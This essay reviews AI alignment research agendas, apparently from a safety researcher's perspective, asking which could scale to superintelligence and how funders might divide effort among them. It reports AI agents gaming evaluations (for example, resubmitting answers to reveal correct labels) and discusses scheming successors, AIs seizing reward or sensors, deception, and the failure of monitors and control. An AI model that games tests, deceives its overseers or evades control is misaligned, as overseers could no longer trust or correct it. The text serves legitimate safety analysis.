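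*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives a hypothetical example in which an AI writes ten papers, each offering evidence that its successor isn't scheming. Together the papers look convincing, but all ten assume the same theory of how models adopt personas, and if that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong. Copies of one AI also share training data and habits of thought, so their mistakes are probably more alike than those of ten human teams.

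The second row is reassuring only if people can tell whether the first handover succeeded. Success would guarantee the other nine, but a misaligned successor that passed every check would look the same as an aligned one.

Supporters who expect something like the third row need to explain why the risk would fall. Cotton-Barratt suggests that an AI that genuinely cared about being aligned, and was honest with itself, might use its full intelligence to become more aligned, even if its values were imperfect at first. He admits that it would be hard to be confident that the AI had started out well enough. Without an explanation like this, the expectation that the tenth handover will succeed is mostly an extrapolation from the first.

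### Research that only looks good

An AI rewarded for convincing research could raise the same problems as Christiano's AI party planner. In 2023 he warned that people who judge such an AI by its proposals miss anything only the AI knows about the consequences, and that judging it by the results gives a capable AI a reason to seize control of the sensors or the reward. He thought neither problem was serious yet, but that both could grow.

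*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that handing alignment research to AI systems could fail even if none of them is scheming, because the research they produce could be misleading. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice, so those that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Some will be mistakes no person would make. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment that could happen only after people had deployed a misaligned system.

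Carlsmith replies that the first automated researchers need only be as good as top human experts. Their supervisors would not have to evaluate superhuman work, and anyone who thinks people could solve alignment alone must already believe that people can recognise good human research. This is a strong answer to critics who demand a supervision method that works on a superintelligence. But as Carlsmith acknowledges, people can usually assume that a human colleague is trying to do good research, and they may not be able to assume the same of an AI. Automated researchers could make fewer mistakes than people and still be more dangerous to rely on if their mistakes were harder to find. The reply also covers only the first handover, since later systems will be better than the experts.

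For later systems, Leike proposes giving the supervisor an AI assistant about as capable as the researcher. He thought the crucial question was whether a smart AI could sneak malicious code past a motivated person who had such an assistant. Experiments with unequal overseers suggest that the answer will vary by task.

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak raises a different objection. He doubts that there will be a pause between the arrival of an expert AI scientist and the widespread use of powerful AI agents. AI's abilities are uneven and companies adopt it gradually, so by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, society will already depend on AI in ways that could do great harm. He also expects safety to need many layers of defence, some built beforehand, rather than a single brilliant insight. An AI that finds software flaws is of little use without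 a secure way to send out updates, and even known remedies spread slowly. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses, but many systems still used it in 2020.

Barak wants developers to spend a constant, sufficiently high share of computing power on safety, instead of waiting for a period when AI works on safety before anything else. His point about insight is weak against Carlsmith, who expects the job to take a huge amount of ordinary research. His point about timing is harder to answer, because Carlsmith himself warns that developers might build an alignment MVP and then not give it enough time or computing power. A plan that depends on a pause should therefore specify which systems developers will hold back, and for how long.

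### How well AI does research now

In 2026, AI agents did well on research problems that come with a score and badly on open-ended ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

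The agents did all the engineering without human help. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and mostly answered criticism by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although AI reviewers had never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. A repeat of the experiment on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, showed nearly all the same weaknesses. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Still, the agents lacked the judgement to tell when they had answered a question, and safety assessments depend on that judgement.

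*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a similar result from the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

Anthropic's agents did much better on a problem with a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine Claude agents to work on training a strong model with a weak model's labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish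 from noise.

The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One was to change a single answer, resubmit, and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues could recognise this as cheating because they knew what a legitimate solution would look like. They expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

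In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten known problems in small models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. On all seven problems where the researchers made the comparison, the agents' best method beat the best idea from a group of 28 experienced people. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%.

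Chen and colleagues also tested something close to a handover. They had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

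This is encouraging evidence for a single step, and a small one, since the two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. Sonnet had also been optimising against the same audit that measured its success. People chose the ten problems, and Sonnet would have had no score to improve for a problem in Opus that nobody had thought to measure. A later version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*.

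## Who sorts agendas this way, and whether the distinction holds

Several researchers make a similar distinction, in different words and for different purposes. ARC contrasts "scalable alignment" with the iterative approach most practitioners take. Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sorted proposals by whether they still work when a system's capability changes. His tests also give a reason for MIRI's abstract research on agents and decisions, since a theory about agents in general would not depend on how capable any one agent is.

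Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in 2023 that most alignment research was either theory with little connection to real models or work on techniques that might help now but would "predictably fail" on superhuman systems. He expected human feedback to fail in this way. He thought the AI companies' plan to extend human feedback with AI assistance was the closest thing to a real plan, but so improvised that it should have been the backup. He was also sceptical of ARC's theoretical work, because progress in deep learning has come mostly from experiments. He wanted researchers to start with a reason to think a method might work on superhuman AI, then test it on present models. He therefore sorts projects by whether they have an argument for scaling, which an experimental project can have and a theoretical one can lack.

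Christiano sorts methods by what could make them fail together. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes three groups of current research and one large exception, interpretability research ambitious enough that developers could train against its results. He thinks people should analyse that work the same way as ARC's.

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* ranks scenarios by how hard alignment might turn out to be, rather than ranking agendas. For each level of difficulty, it describes which technique would be enough. At level 2, careful human feedback works, perhaps because models naturally tend towards honesty. On this view, whether human feedback scales depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody yet knows.

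### Counting agendas by target case

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has the most systematic classification. It gives agendas a "target case", meaning the levels of alignment difficulty at which an agenda is meant to help. The table counts these labels for 29 of the review's roughly 70 agendas.

| Target case | What the world is like | Agendas | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
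| Average, also called optimistic | Models' written reasoning is faithful, their goals are short-term, and deceiving people without practice is hard | 18 | Red-teaming, monitoring of written reasoning, weak-to-strong generalisation |
| Pessimistic | Somewhere between the other two | 5 | Lie detectors, removing dangerous knowledge from models |
| Worst-case | AI systems commonly seek power, deceive people at the first attempt, hide messages in their outputs and interfere with their own training | 5 | AI control, reverse engineering of networks, ARC's search for explanations |
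| Varies | Depends on the version | 1 | Assistance games, in which an AI learns what people want while helping them |

The worst-case label for ARC comes from the review's online entry *Heuristic explanations*. The entry *Inference-time*, on steering a model while it runs, has an average-case label and lists the same favourable assumptions as the rest of iterative alignment. The 29 leave out most theoretical agendas, which probably get worst-case labels more often, so the average-case share of 62% is likely too high for the whole field.

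The reviewers call these labels their "best guess". They divided the agendas among themselves, asked ten friends in AI safety to read a draft of about 80 pages, and asked 50 researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best. Arb Research reports no test of whether two people would independently choose the same label.

Such a test would be useful, because researchers have disputed the labels before. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* classed an agenda called "Altair agent foundations" as worst-case, and the researcher behind it replied that it was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case". Another researcher, who works on collective intelligence, objected that the work was meant to help however difficult alignment turned out to be, not only in the optimistic case. Two complaints are too few to give an error rate, but the reviewers, who had spent about an hour on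 each entry, accepted the first at once and moved the agenda a full step on a three-step scale.

The labels have also changed meaning. Arb Research took them from Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research*, which observes that most machine-learning research tries to improve a model's average performance and argues that research to prevent misalignment should focus on the worst case. Ngo asks which of a model's failures a researcher studies, while Arb Research asks how difficult alignment will be. Red-teamers hunt for rare failures, so their work is worst-case in Ngo's sense, but the 2025 review labels it average-case. That is defensible, since attacking a model helps less if the model can recognise the attack and hide its aims. Still, a reader who knew only one meaning would misread the label.

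### What a target case leaves out

A worst-case label doesn't imply that a method scales. AI control is the clearest example. Its researchers make a worst-case assumption about the AI's motives, that it is actively trying to sabotage their work. But the AI they have in mind is an early transformative system, and Christiano reports that even people who are optimistic about control usually expect it to break down at some point. Commenters on the 2024 review argued about this. One called the turn towards control "giving up", because nobody can hold a smarter being that wants to escape. Another replied that control widens the safety margin and lets people get useful work from more capable AI than they otherwise could. Both could be right, because the first was thinking of superintelligence and the second of the systems that come before it.

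An average-case label doesn't show that an agenda is scalable by hope, either. Its supporters may have a good argument that the favourable assumptions will stay true, or may only want to make present models safer. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator also needs to know what supporters claim the agenda will achieve. A second classification on the review's website, *Orthodox Problems*, helps with this. It lists 26 agendas as relevant to the problem that a superintelligence can fool human supervisors, and 13 as relevant to the problem that it can hack software supervisors.

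Six of the 18 average-case agendas appear under at least one of those two problems, including the monitoring of written reasoning and weak-to-strong generalisation. The reviewers judge that these six would help with superintelligent AI if they succeeded, but that they target a world where AI is fairly easy to align. Such an agenda is scalable by hope unless it comes with an argument that these favourable conditions will last until superintelligence arrives. The other 12 may just have more modest goals.

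### Whether methods can scale if present models are not aligned

In a 2026 discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a commenter questioned whether current methods can be said to scale at all. Christiano had written that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, and also that existing methods have a 70–80% chance of not breaking down before broadly superhuman AI. The commenter found these statements contradictory and asked how anyone could describe the methods as scaling to superintelligence if they have not aligned today's systems.

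Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant only that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over, and he doesn't expect present systems to take over. He also thinks developers are far from the limits of existing methods and could greatly reduce the risk by pushing those methods harder.

This removes the contradiction, and it exposes a gap in his older definition, which counted a technique as scalable if it works "just as well" when the underlying AI becomes more powerful. Taken literally, that includes a technique that works badly today and equally badly on a superintelligence. The 2026 wording adds a minimum standard, but a low one. A model can meet it by doing competitive work without taking over, even if it hacks another company to earn reward. Someone who says that current methods will probably scale in this sense is therefore not predicting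 that AI will do what people intend.

The commenter asked which methods Christiano had in mind, since most of what companies call alignment looked like ordinary reinforcement learning with hand-adjusted rewards. Christiano said he did include adjusting training environments, along with training on documents about the intended behaviour and having an AI model monitor real use. The commenter replied that the case for aligning superintelligence through short-sighted adjustments to training environments was very weak, though not impossible.

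Neither changed the other's mind about the odds, and they were partly judging different things. Christiano was estimating whether some version of the existing methods would be adequate with enough effort, while the commenter was judging the versions that companies use. The claim that some version works is much harder to refute than a claim about particular versions. A verdict on "existing methods" is of little use until someone says which methods, how much effort and what counts as success.

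### Every design has assumptions that could be false

A sceptic could argue that the distinction does not hold, because every agenda may rest on hopes, even if some document theirs better than others. Debate needs judges whose mistakes are not systematic, Guaranteed Safe AI needs a sound model of the world, and ARC needs a score that AI cannot fool.

Another commenter on Christiano's post took this further, describing alignment as a relation between a model, the people it serves, their purposes and the situation. Following an instruction literally can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, because of facts that are in neither the instruction nor the network. The commenter complained that researchers often represent all of this with one abstraction, such as a reward function, a catastrophe detector or a specification, then reason rigorously about everything else and hope the abstraction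 will provide most of the alignment.

Christiano has conceded something similar about ARC. One reader thought ARC's work clearly belonged with research on how models generalise, whose assumptions ARC hopes to avoid. Christiano saw an important difference, because ARC wants a training objective that directly measures how the model would behave in situations developers can't create in the lab. But any description of the real world has to be learned from data, and ARC's method depends on how those descriptions generalise, so he accepted that the reader's classification was fair.

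The best answer to the sceptic is that the labels describe arguments, and an argument is more useful when its assumptions are explicit, because people can test them. For example, experimenters have tested whether a debater can push judges in a predictable direction. If someone says only that a method has worked so far, critics can do no more than test it on the next model.

That answer preserves the distinction but counts some agendas that extrapolate as scalable by design. If stating assumptions were enough, Google DeepMind's agenda would qualify, because it explicitly assumes approximate continuity. But continuity gives no reason to think that today's methods will work on the next model, only that developers would probably have time to notice if they didn't. An agenda of this kind gives a reason to think developers could correct mistakes, which is valuable but doesn't show that the method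 scales.

### Standards that nobody can state exactly

The builder–breaker method depends on what counts as a plausible failure story, and two careful people could reach opposite verdicts on the same one.

People can use a term consistently before anyone has defined it, though. ARC does this with "mechanistic" by listing inferences that are not allowed in a mechanistic argument. Critics of a design could similarly publish the failure stories they accept and the ones they reject, so that others could see how they tell the two apart.

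This works well for bad designs, whose failures nobody disputes, but less well for good ones. As builders deal with the obvious failures, the remaining failure stories become stranger, and the verdict depends more on which ones each person finds plausible. The label "by design" is therefore least reliable for the agendas that come closest to deserving it. ARC began to see this problem in its prize contest, when it became unsure of a few of its own counterexamples.

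If "by design" meant working for arbitrarily capable AI, the standard would have the opposite problem. It would be clear, but perhaps no agenda would meet it. Ammann excludes AI that could discover and exploit new physics by reasoning alone, and Carlsmith doubts that people today should aim for safety at all scales.

Attaching a range to the label solves this, but supporters could then choose whatever range makes their agenda look good. Training on human ratings, for example, works almost by definition for "AI whose plans the raters understand". But nobody can tell when an AI has left that range, because a rater who misses a hidden danger will also believe that they understood the plan. For a range to be fair, people must be able to check whether an AI falls within it without already knowing whether the method is working. DeepMind's limit, AI no better than the top 1% of skilled adults at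 non-physical tasks, roughly passes this test. It would be hard to measure exactly, but people could see when an AI had clearly exceeded it.

### A loaded word and agendas with several parts

"Hope" suggests wishful thinking, so the label could bias a reader against an agenda before they have looked at the evidence. It also suggests that success is unlikely, which is badly misleading here. By Christiano's estimates, the methods that rely on extrapolation are more likely to work than ARC's search for explanations, part of which he himself calls "our hope". ARC's search is worth pursuing because it might still work if those methods fail.

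"Extrapolated" would place the burden of proof on people who extrapolate, as a defender of "hope" might want, without suggesting that anyone is being careless. Whichever word evaluators use, they should use it only to describe the kind of support an agenda has, and estimate the agenda's chances separately.

Giving a whole agenda one label is harder to defend. Arb Research describes an agenda as an abstraction that covers many papers and organisations in a "messy" way. Some agendas are coherent, such as Anthropic's work on circuits inside networks. But iterative alignment is "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious", so there may be nobody who could state its argument.

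Even a coherent agenda can have a proof in one part and an extrapolation in another. A gatekeeper's proof may cover every action an AI could take, while the people who wrote the specification are trusting that they have thought of every harm. Labeling the agenda by its weakest part is right for deciding whether to rely on the finished system. But it doesn't help researchers decide what to work on, because an agenda with one unsupported assumption would get the same label as an agenda with ten.

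### Sorting assumptions instead of agendas

A better approach is to sort an agenda's assumptions by whether each becomes safer or riskier to rely on as AI becomes more capable. Evaluators can do this without agreeing on what an agenda is, and they can do it as easily for an agenda with several parts as for one with a single argument.

Christiano's comparison of ARC's approach with others focuses on a single assumption, that developers can avoid training-gaming by adjusting the details of training. Most other approaches need this assumption, but ARC's does not. The assumption looks riskier for more capable models, since they are better at working out what training will reward. ARC's approach relies on other assumptions instead, such as that explanations are not much harder to find than behaviours.

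The table applies the question to Guaranteed Safe AI, which offers proofs, and to iterative alignment, which relies mostly on extrapolation. The assumptions come from each agenda's supporters and reviewers, and the directions are judgements open to dispute.

| Agenda | Assumption | As AI becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed Safe AI | The world model allows for everything the AI can cause | Riskier, because the AI can find effects that the model leaves out |
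| Guaranteed Safe AI | The specification captures harm | Riskier, because there are more ways to do harm within its limits |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Someone can complete the proof | Safer for a given system, because AI gets better at finding proofs |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | People act only on certified outputs | Riskier, because uncertified advice becomes more tempting |
| Iterative alignment | Noisy ratings still reveal what people want | Safer while people can judge the work, because better models infer more from the same ratings |
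| Iterative alignment | Models learn roughly human concepts | Unclear |
| Iterative alignment | Deceiving people without practice is hard | Riskier |
| Iterative alignment | A model's written reasoning is partly readable | Probably riskier, because models may get better at controlling what they write |

The two agendas look more alike in this table than their reputations suggest. Each has an assumption that gets safer, and Guaranteed Safe AI has three that get riskier, despite its proofs and its reputation for being scalable by design.

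The agendas differ more in where the evidence for their assumptions comes from. People can audit a specification or compare a world model with measurements without asking the AI anything. The evidence that models find deception hard, or write down their real reasons, comes mostly from watching the models, and a model that was good at deception would produce much the same evidence. An assumption that gets riskier with capability is far more worrying if the AI can also hide that the assumption has failed. This is a strong argument for formal methods, but a limited one, because a patient AI could behave exactly as the world model predicts until it found a gap worth exploiting.

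Sorting by direction has its own weaknesses. The direction is often unknown, as it is for human concepts, and it can depend on which system improves. Raters become less likely to notice a hidden danger if only the AI they are checking improves, but perhaps more likely if their AI assistants improve faster. Experiments can also contradict a reasonable guess about the direction, as when lie-detector oversight worked better on larger models.

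The direction also does not indicate how likely an assumption is to be true. Suppose one agenda needs an assumption that is 95% likely to hold for today's AI and ten percentage points less likely at each later level of capability. Another needs a mathematical claim that is 60% likely to be true, whatever the AI can do. The first agenda's assumption is more likely to hold for the next three levels, at 85%, 75% and 65%, but less likely from the fourth, at 55%. An evaluator who considered only direction would choose the second agenda even for the next model. Considering only today's odds would lead to choosing the first even for a superintelligence. The assessment should therefore give both the direction and today's odds, along with the level of capability at which someone plans to rely on the method.

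With these additions, "scalable by design" can have a stricter meaning. A method qualifies over a stated range of capability if none of the assumptions it needs gets riskier within that range, or if its supporters can show that the added risk stays small. Debate, Guaranteed Safe AI and ARC's plan all fail this test for broadly superhuman AI, because each depends on at least one judge, model or score that a more capable AI could exploit. Part of each passes, though. The original debate theorem already assumes perfect play, the gatekeeper's proof in Guaranteed Safe AI covers every choice the AI could make, and the truth of ARC's claim that every computation has an explanation doesn't depend on what the computation can do.

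## Using the verdict to divide research effort

Even if a method would scale, a funder still has to ask whether anyone will finish it in time. ARC's plan needs several ingredients to work together. If there were four, each with an independent 56% chance of working, the plan would have only about a 10% chance. A method that stops working at some level of capability can still prevent a disaster below that level. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), doubts that any current line of research, including his own field of interpretability, will give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He still thinks interpretability's value for earlier systems "would be enough to justify investment".

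To divide money or people, a funder therefore needs estimates that the verdict doesn't provide: how likely existing methods are to break down, how likely an ambitious agenda is to succeed in time, how much both depend on the same facts, and how much difference one more researcher would make to each.

### Christiano's estimate for ARC

Christiano's 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals is one part of a larger estimate in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and that working on the problem now makes success significantly more likely. Including some smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would cut the overall risk by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

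He doesn't show the steps in between, but his replies to commenters suggest how to fill them in. A takeover could happen even if existing methods are good enough in principle, because developers might apply them badly. People could also avoid a takeover after those methods break down, by finding a new method or agreeing not to build AI they can't control. Suppose the chance of a breakdown is 25%, the middle of Christiano's range, and that a takeover follows in 50% of those cases and in 10% of the others. The overall risk is then

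0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%.

Now suppose ARC's work raises the chance of a usable new method from 6% to 10%, and that with this method a breakdown would be no more dangerous than the other cases. The risk falls by

0.25 × 4% × (50% − 10%) = 0.4 percentage points.

The 50%, the 10% and the rise from 6% to 10% are illustrations chosen to reproduce Christiano's answer, and other combinations would also produce it. His own figures are guesses about an organisation he headed, and he was also recruiting for it in the post where he gave them.

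### Changing the assumptions

Another project might help developers apply existing methods better and lower the takeover risk from 10% to about 9.5% if no breakdown occurs. This would also cut the overall risk by 0.4 percentage points, so the two projects start out equal.

The table shows the effect of changing the assumptions, using illustrative figures throughout. With half as much time, the improvement project achieves half as much because its results arrive steadily. ARC has to complete several stages in order, so its added chance of success is assumed to fall to a quarter.

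| Assumption changed | Overall risk without either project | Reduction from ARC (points) | Reduction from applying existing methods better (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Breakdown is twice as likely (50%) | 30% | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Breakdown is only 5% likely | 12% | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Half the time | 20% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Half the time, and breakdown is twice as likely | 30% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

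The chance of a breakdown matters most. If it is 5%, ARC is worth about a sixth as much as the improvement project, and if it is 50%, ARC is worth three times as much. The effect of time depends heavily on the assumption about stages. If ARC's chance of success fell only in proportion to the time available, the two projects would remain equal in value.

Researchers' views on breakdown vary about as widely as the figures in the table. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, since he expects current strategies to be enough. Christiano is more pessimistic and, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This doesn't contradict his 20–30% chance of breakdown, which covers all existing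 methods together and only the period before broadly superhuman AI. But if those methods share a weakness, a 50% chance of breakdown would not be an unreasonable guess.

### Choosing bets that fail for different reasons

Suppose all existing methods fail together in 25% of cases. A new method that works exactly when at least one existing method does has a 75% chance of working, but it leaves the chance of total failure at 25%. An independent method with only a 10% chance of working lowers it to 22.5%. A funder who ranked the two by their chance of success would choose the one that doesn't reduce the chance of total failure.

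An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes "putting up bumpers", a strategy of building many "largely-independent" lines of defence, including interpretability audits, red-teaming and monitoring soon after release. Adding more defences is an excellent use of money if they are independent, but would soon stop helping if they share weaknesses, as Christiano expects. Anyone proposing another defence should therefore be able to describe a failure that it would catch and the existing ones would miss.

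ARC's bet isn't fully independent either. Its plan needs a score for good behaviour that a capable AI cannot fool, and existing methods may fail because AI learns to fool every score people have. If this connection halved ARC's added chance of success where existing methods fail, its benefit would drop from 0.4 to 0.2 points, even if ARC's average chance of success were still 10%. A list of each agenda's assumptions helps a funder most by revealing connections like this.

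Christiano argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising as ARC, some would succeed. Twenty independent projects with a 10% chance each would have an 88% chance of at least one success, but if the same fact determined whether all twenty succeeded, the chance would still be 10%. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, is trying to build a portfolio of this kind through his new non-profit, Resolution, which is pursuing several neglected research bets. In an interview with Reed (2026), he said that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

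### The case for designing new methods early

If existing methods break down, Christiano expects people to have months or years, not decades, to find something else. He imagines that period as chaotic, with immediate threats taking up most of people's attention. AI would speed up much of the work, but its conceptual research might still be "slop" that only looks good in the short term. People might also struggle to understand an AI's solution quickly enough to trust it.

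Christiano doubts that waiting would help, because he thinks the breakdown itself is unlikely to suggest a remedy. He also thinks researchers can already picture the systems they need to align. In 2016 he described how powerful AI might come from large neural networks trained with reinforcement learning and equipped with memory and attention. He considers this a good description of AI in 2026, and expects AI to change even less before it becomes broadly superhuman.

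*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) makes a case for doing much of the research late if nobody can arrange a global pause. Companies that take alignment seriously would pause for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allowed, perhaps two or six months, and spend that time on alignment research. They would pause at the last possible moment, so that AI systems on the brink of superintelligence could help. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation.

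An hour of research may well achieve far more with such help than it does today. But six months is little time to decide what a solution would look like, and Christiano expects people to struggle in that period to start ambitious projects that nobody has already systematised. Early work would be most valuable if it left a precise problem that AI could then work on quickly. ARC is preparing for this by hiring someone to lead the automation of its own research. A vague programme would be much less useful, because scarce human researchers would still have to make it precise.

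### The case for improving existing methods

Christiano counts poor implementation among the main arguments against projects like ARC. He thinks technical people should, by default, work on reducing the chance of failure in cases where existing methods could work in principle. In the illustration above, those cases account for 7.5 of the 20 points of risk.

Improvements to existing methods are also useful sooner. If developers fix a gap in their monitoring, the next model they train is safer, whereas most of ARC's benefit comes only if its method works on large trained networks. The two kinds of work also partly depend on each other, because better monitoring could delay the point at which existing methods stop working and so give ARC more time. A funder who put everything into ARC could leave it with less time than it needs.

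This argument is weaker for a researcher whose skills suit only one agenda. Someone who is excellent at the mathematics of random networks may be no better than average at finding flaws in a company's training environments.

### What the forecasts of November 2026 change

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, from which they calculate that AI already makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. The new forecasts respond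 to real evidence, but less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

Others expect a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, puts the same chance above 50%. Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone except AI company leaders had expected slower progress. But 18 months is a short record, and progress may not stay as fast.

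Shorter forecasts for the arrival of far more capable systems mostly favour methods that developers can use now, because ARC is less likely to finish in time. They also make it riskier to postpone design work, since there may not be time for it later. If the wait is longer, ARC has more time to succeed, but researchers also have time to see how well existing methods keep working before committing many people to a replacement.

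The disagreement makes little difference to the choice. Suppose the table's "half the time" row represents an early intelligence explosion and its first row a later one. If the early case has a 50% chance, the expected reduction is 0.25 points from ARC and 0.30 from the improvement project. At Erdil's 20%, the figures are 0.34 and 0.36. The expected reductions are close in both cases, so a funder could reasonably support both projects without first deciding when superintelligence will arrive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, recommends being ready for either case. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and rejects plans that need more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, as well as plans that have no fallback if progress is slower.

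A funder can also revise the decision, because if ARC's bet is going to fail, ARC may find out by August 2027. If ARC had a 50% chance of detecting such a failure by then, and didn't find one, the bet's chance of success would rise from 10% to about 18%. A clear failure would free ARC's researchers for other work, but on the shortest forecasts it could come too late for them to achieve much elsewhere.

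### Where researchers work now

The best public breakdown by agenda comes from Arb Research, which estimated full-time staff for many of the agendas in its 2025 review.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | More than 500 |
| Safeguards such as classifiers and monitors | More than 100 |
| Red-teaming | More than 100 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 |
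| Guaranteed Safe AI | 10–100 |
| AI control | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 2–20 |
| Proofs that a safety process works given enough resources | 5–10 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 |
| ARC's search for explanations | 1–10 |

At least 700 people work on the first three agendas. Guaranteed Safe AI, the proofs about safety processes, Scientist AI and ARC's search together have between 17 and 130. These totals are rough, because the reviewers worked quickly and may have counted one person under several agendas.

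*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts by organisation and gives a very different headcount for the companies. It estimates that about 600 people work in technical AI safety, including 85 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. The company figures differ largely because this count covers teams that work full-time on safety, while Arb Research includes post-training teams "in some sense". Commenters thought the company figures were too low, and one suspected that the total should be 50–100% higher. The count lists four people at ARC and 13 across all active groups under theory, agent foundations or provably safe AI, or about 2% of the total. The 13 exclude theorists at larger organisations and ten people at LawZero.

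On either count, very few people work on the agendas with the strongest arguments for scaling. If each doubling of an agenda's staff brings that agenda the same benefit, going from four people to five brings about a third of the benefit of a doubling, while going from 500 to 501 brings about a 350th. An extra researcher would then do more good in the small group unless doubling the large group were worth over 110 times as much as doubling the small one.

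Real teams don't follow this rule exactly. A group of four may have nobody free to train newcomers, and ARC was also looking for a chief of staff in August, so it needed more than researchers. But the gap is wide enough that the smallest agendas could probably grow several times over before an extra person would be more useful elsewhere, and even fifty recruits would be less than a tenth of the people on iterative alignment. Christiano himself thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into building scientific understanding, with only "a bit of effort" for the most promising routes to fundamentally new methods.
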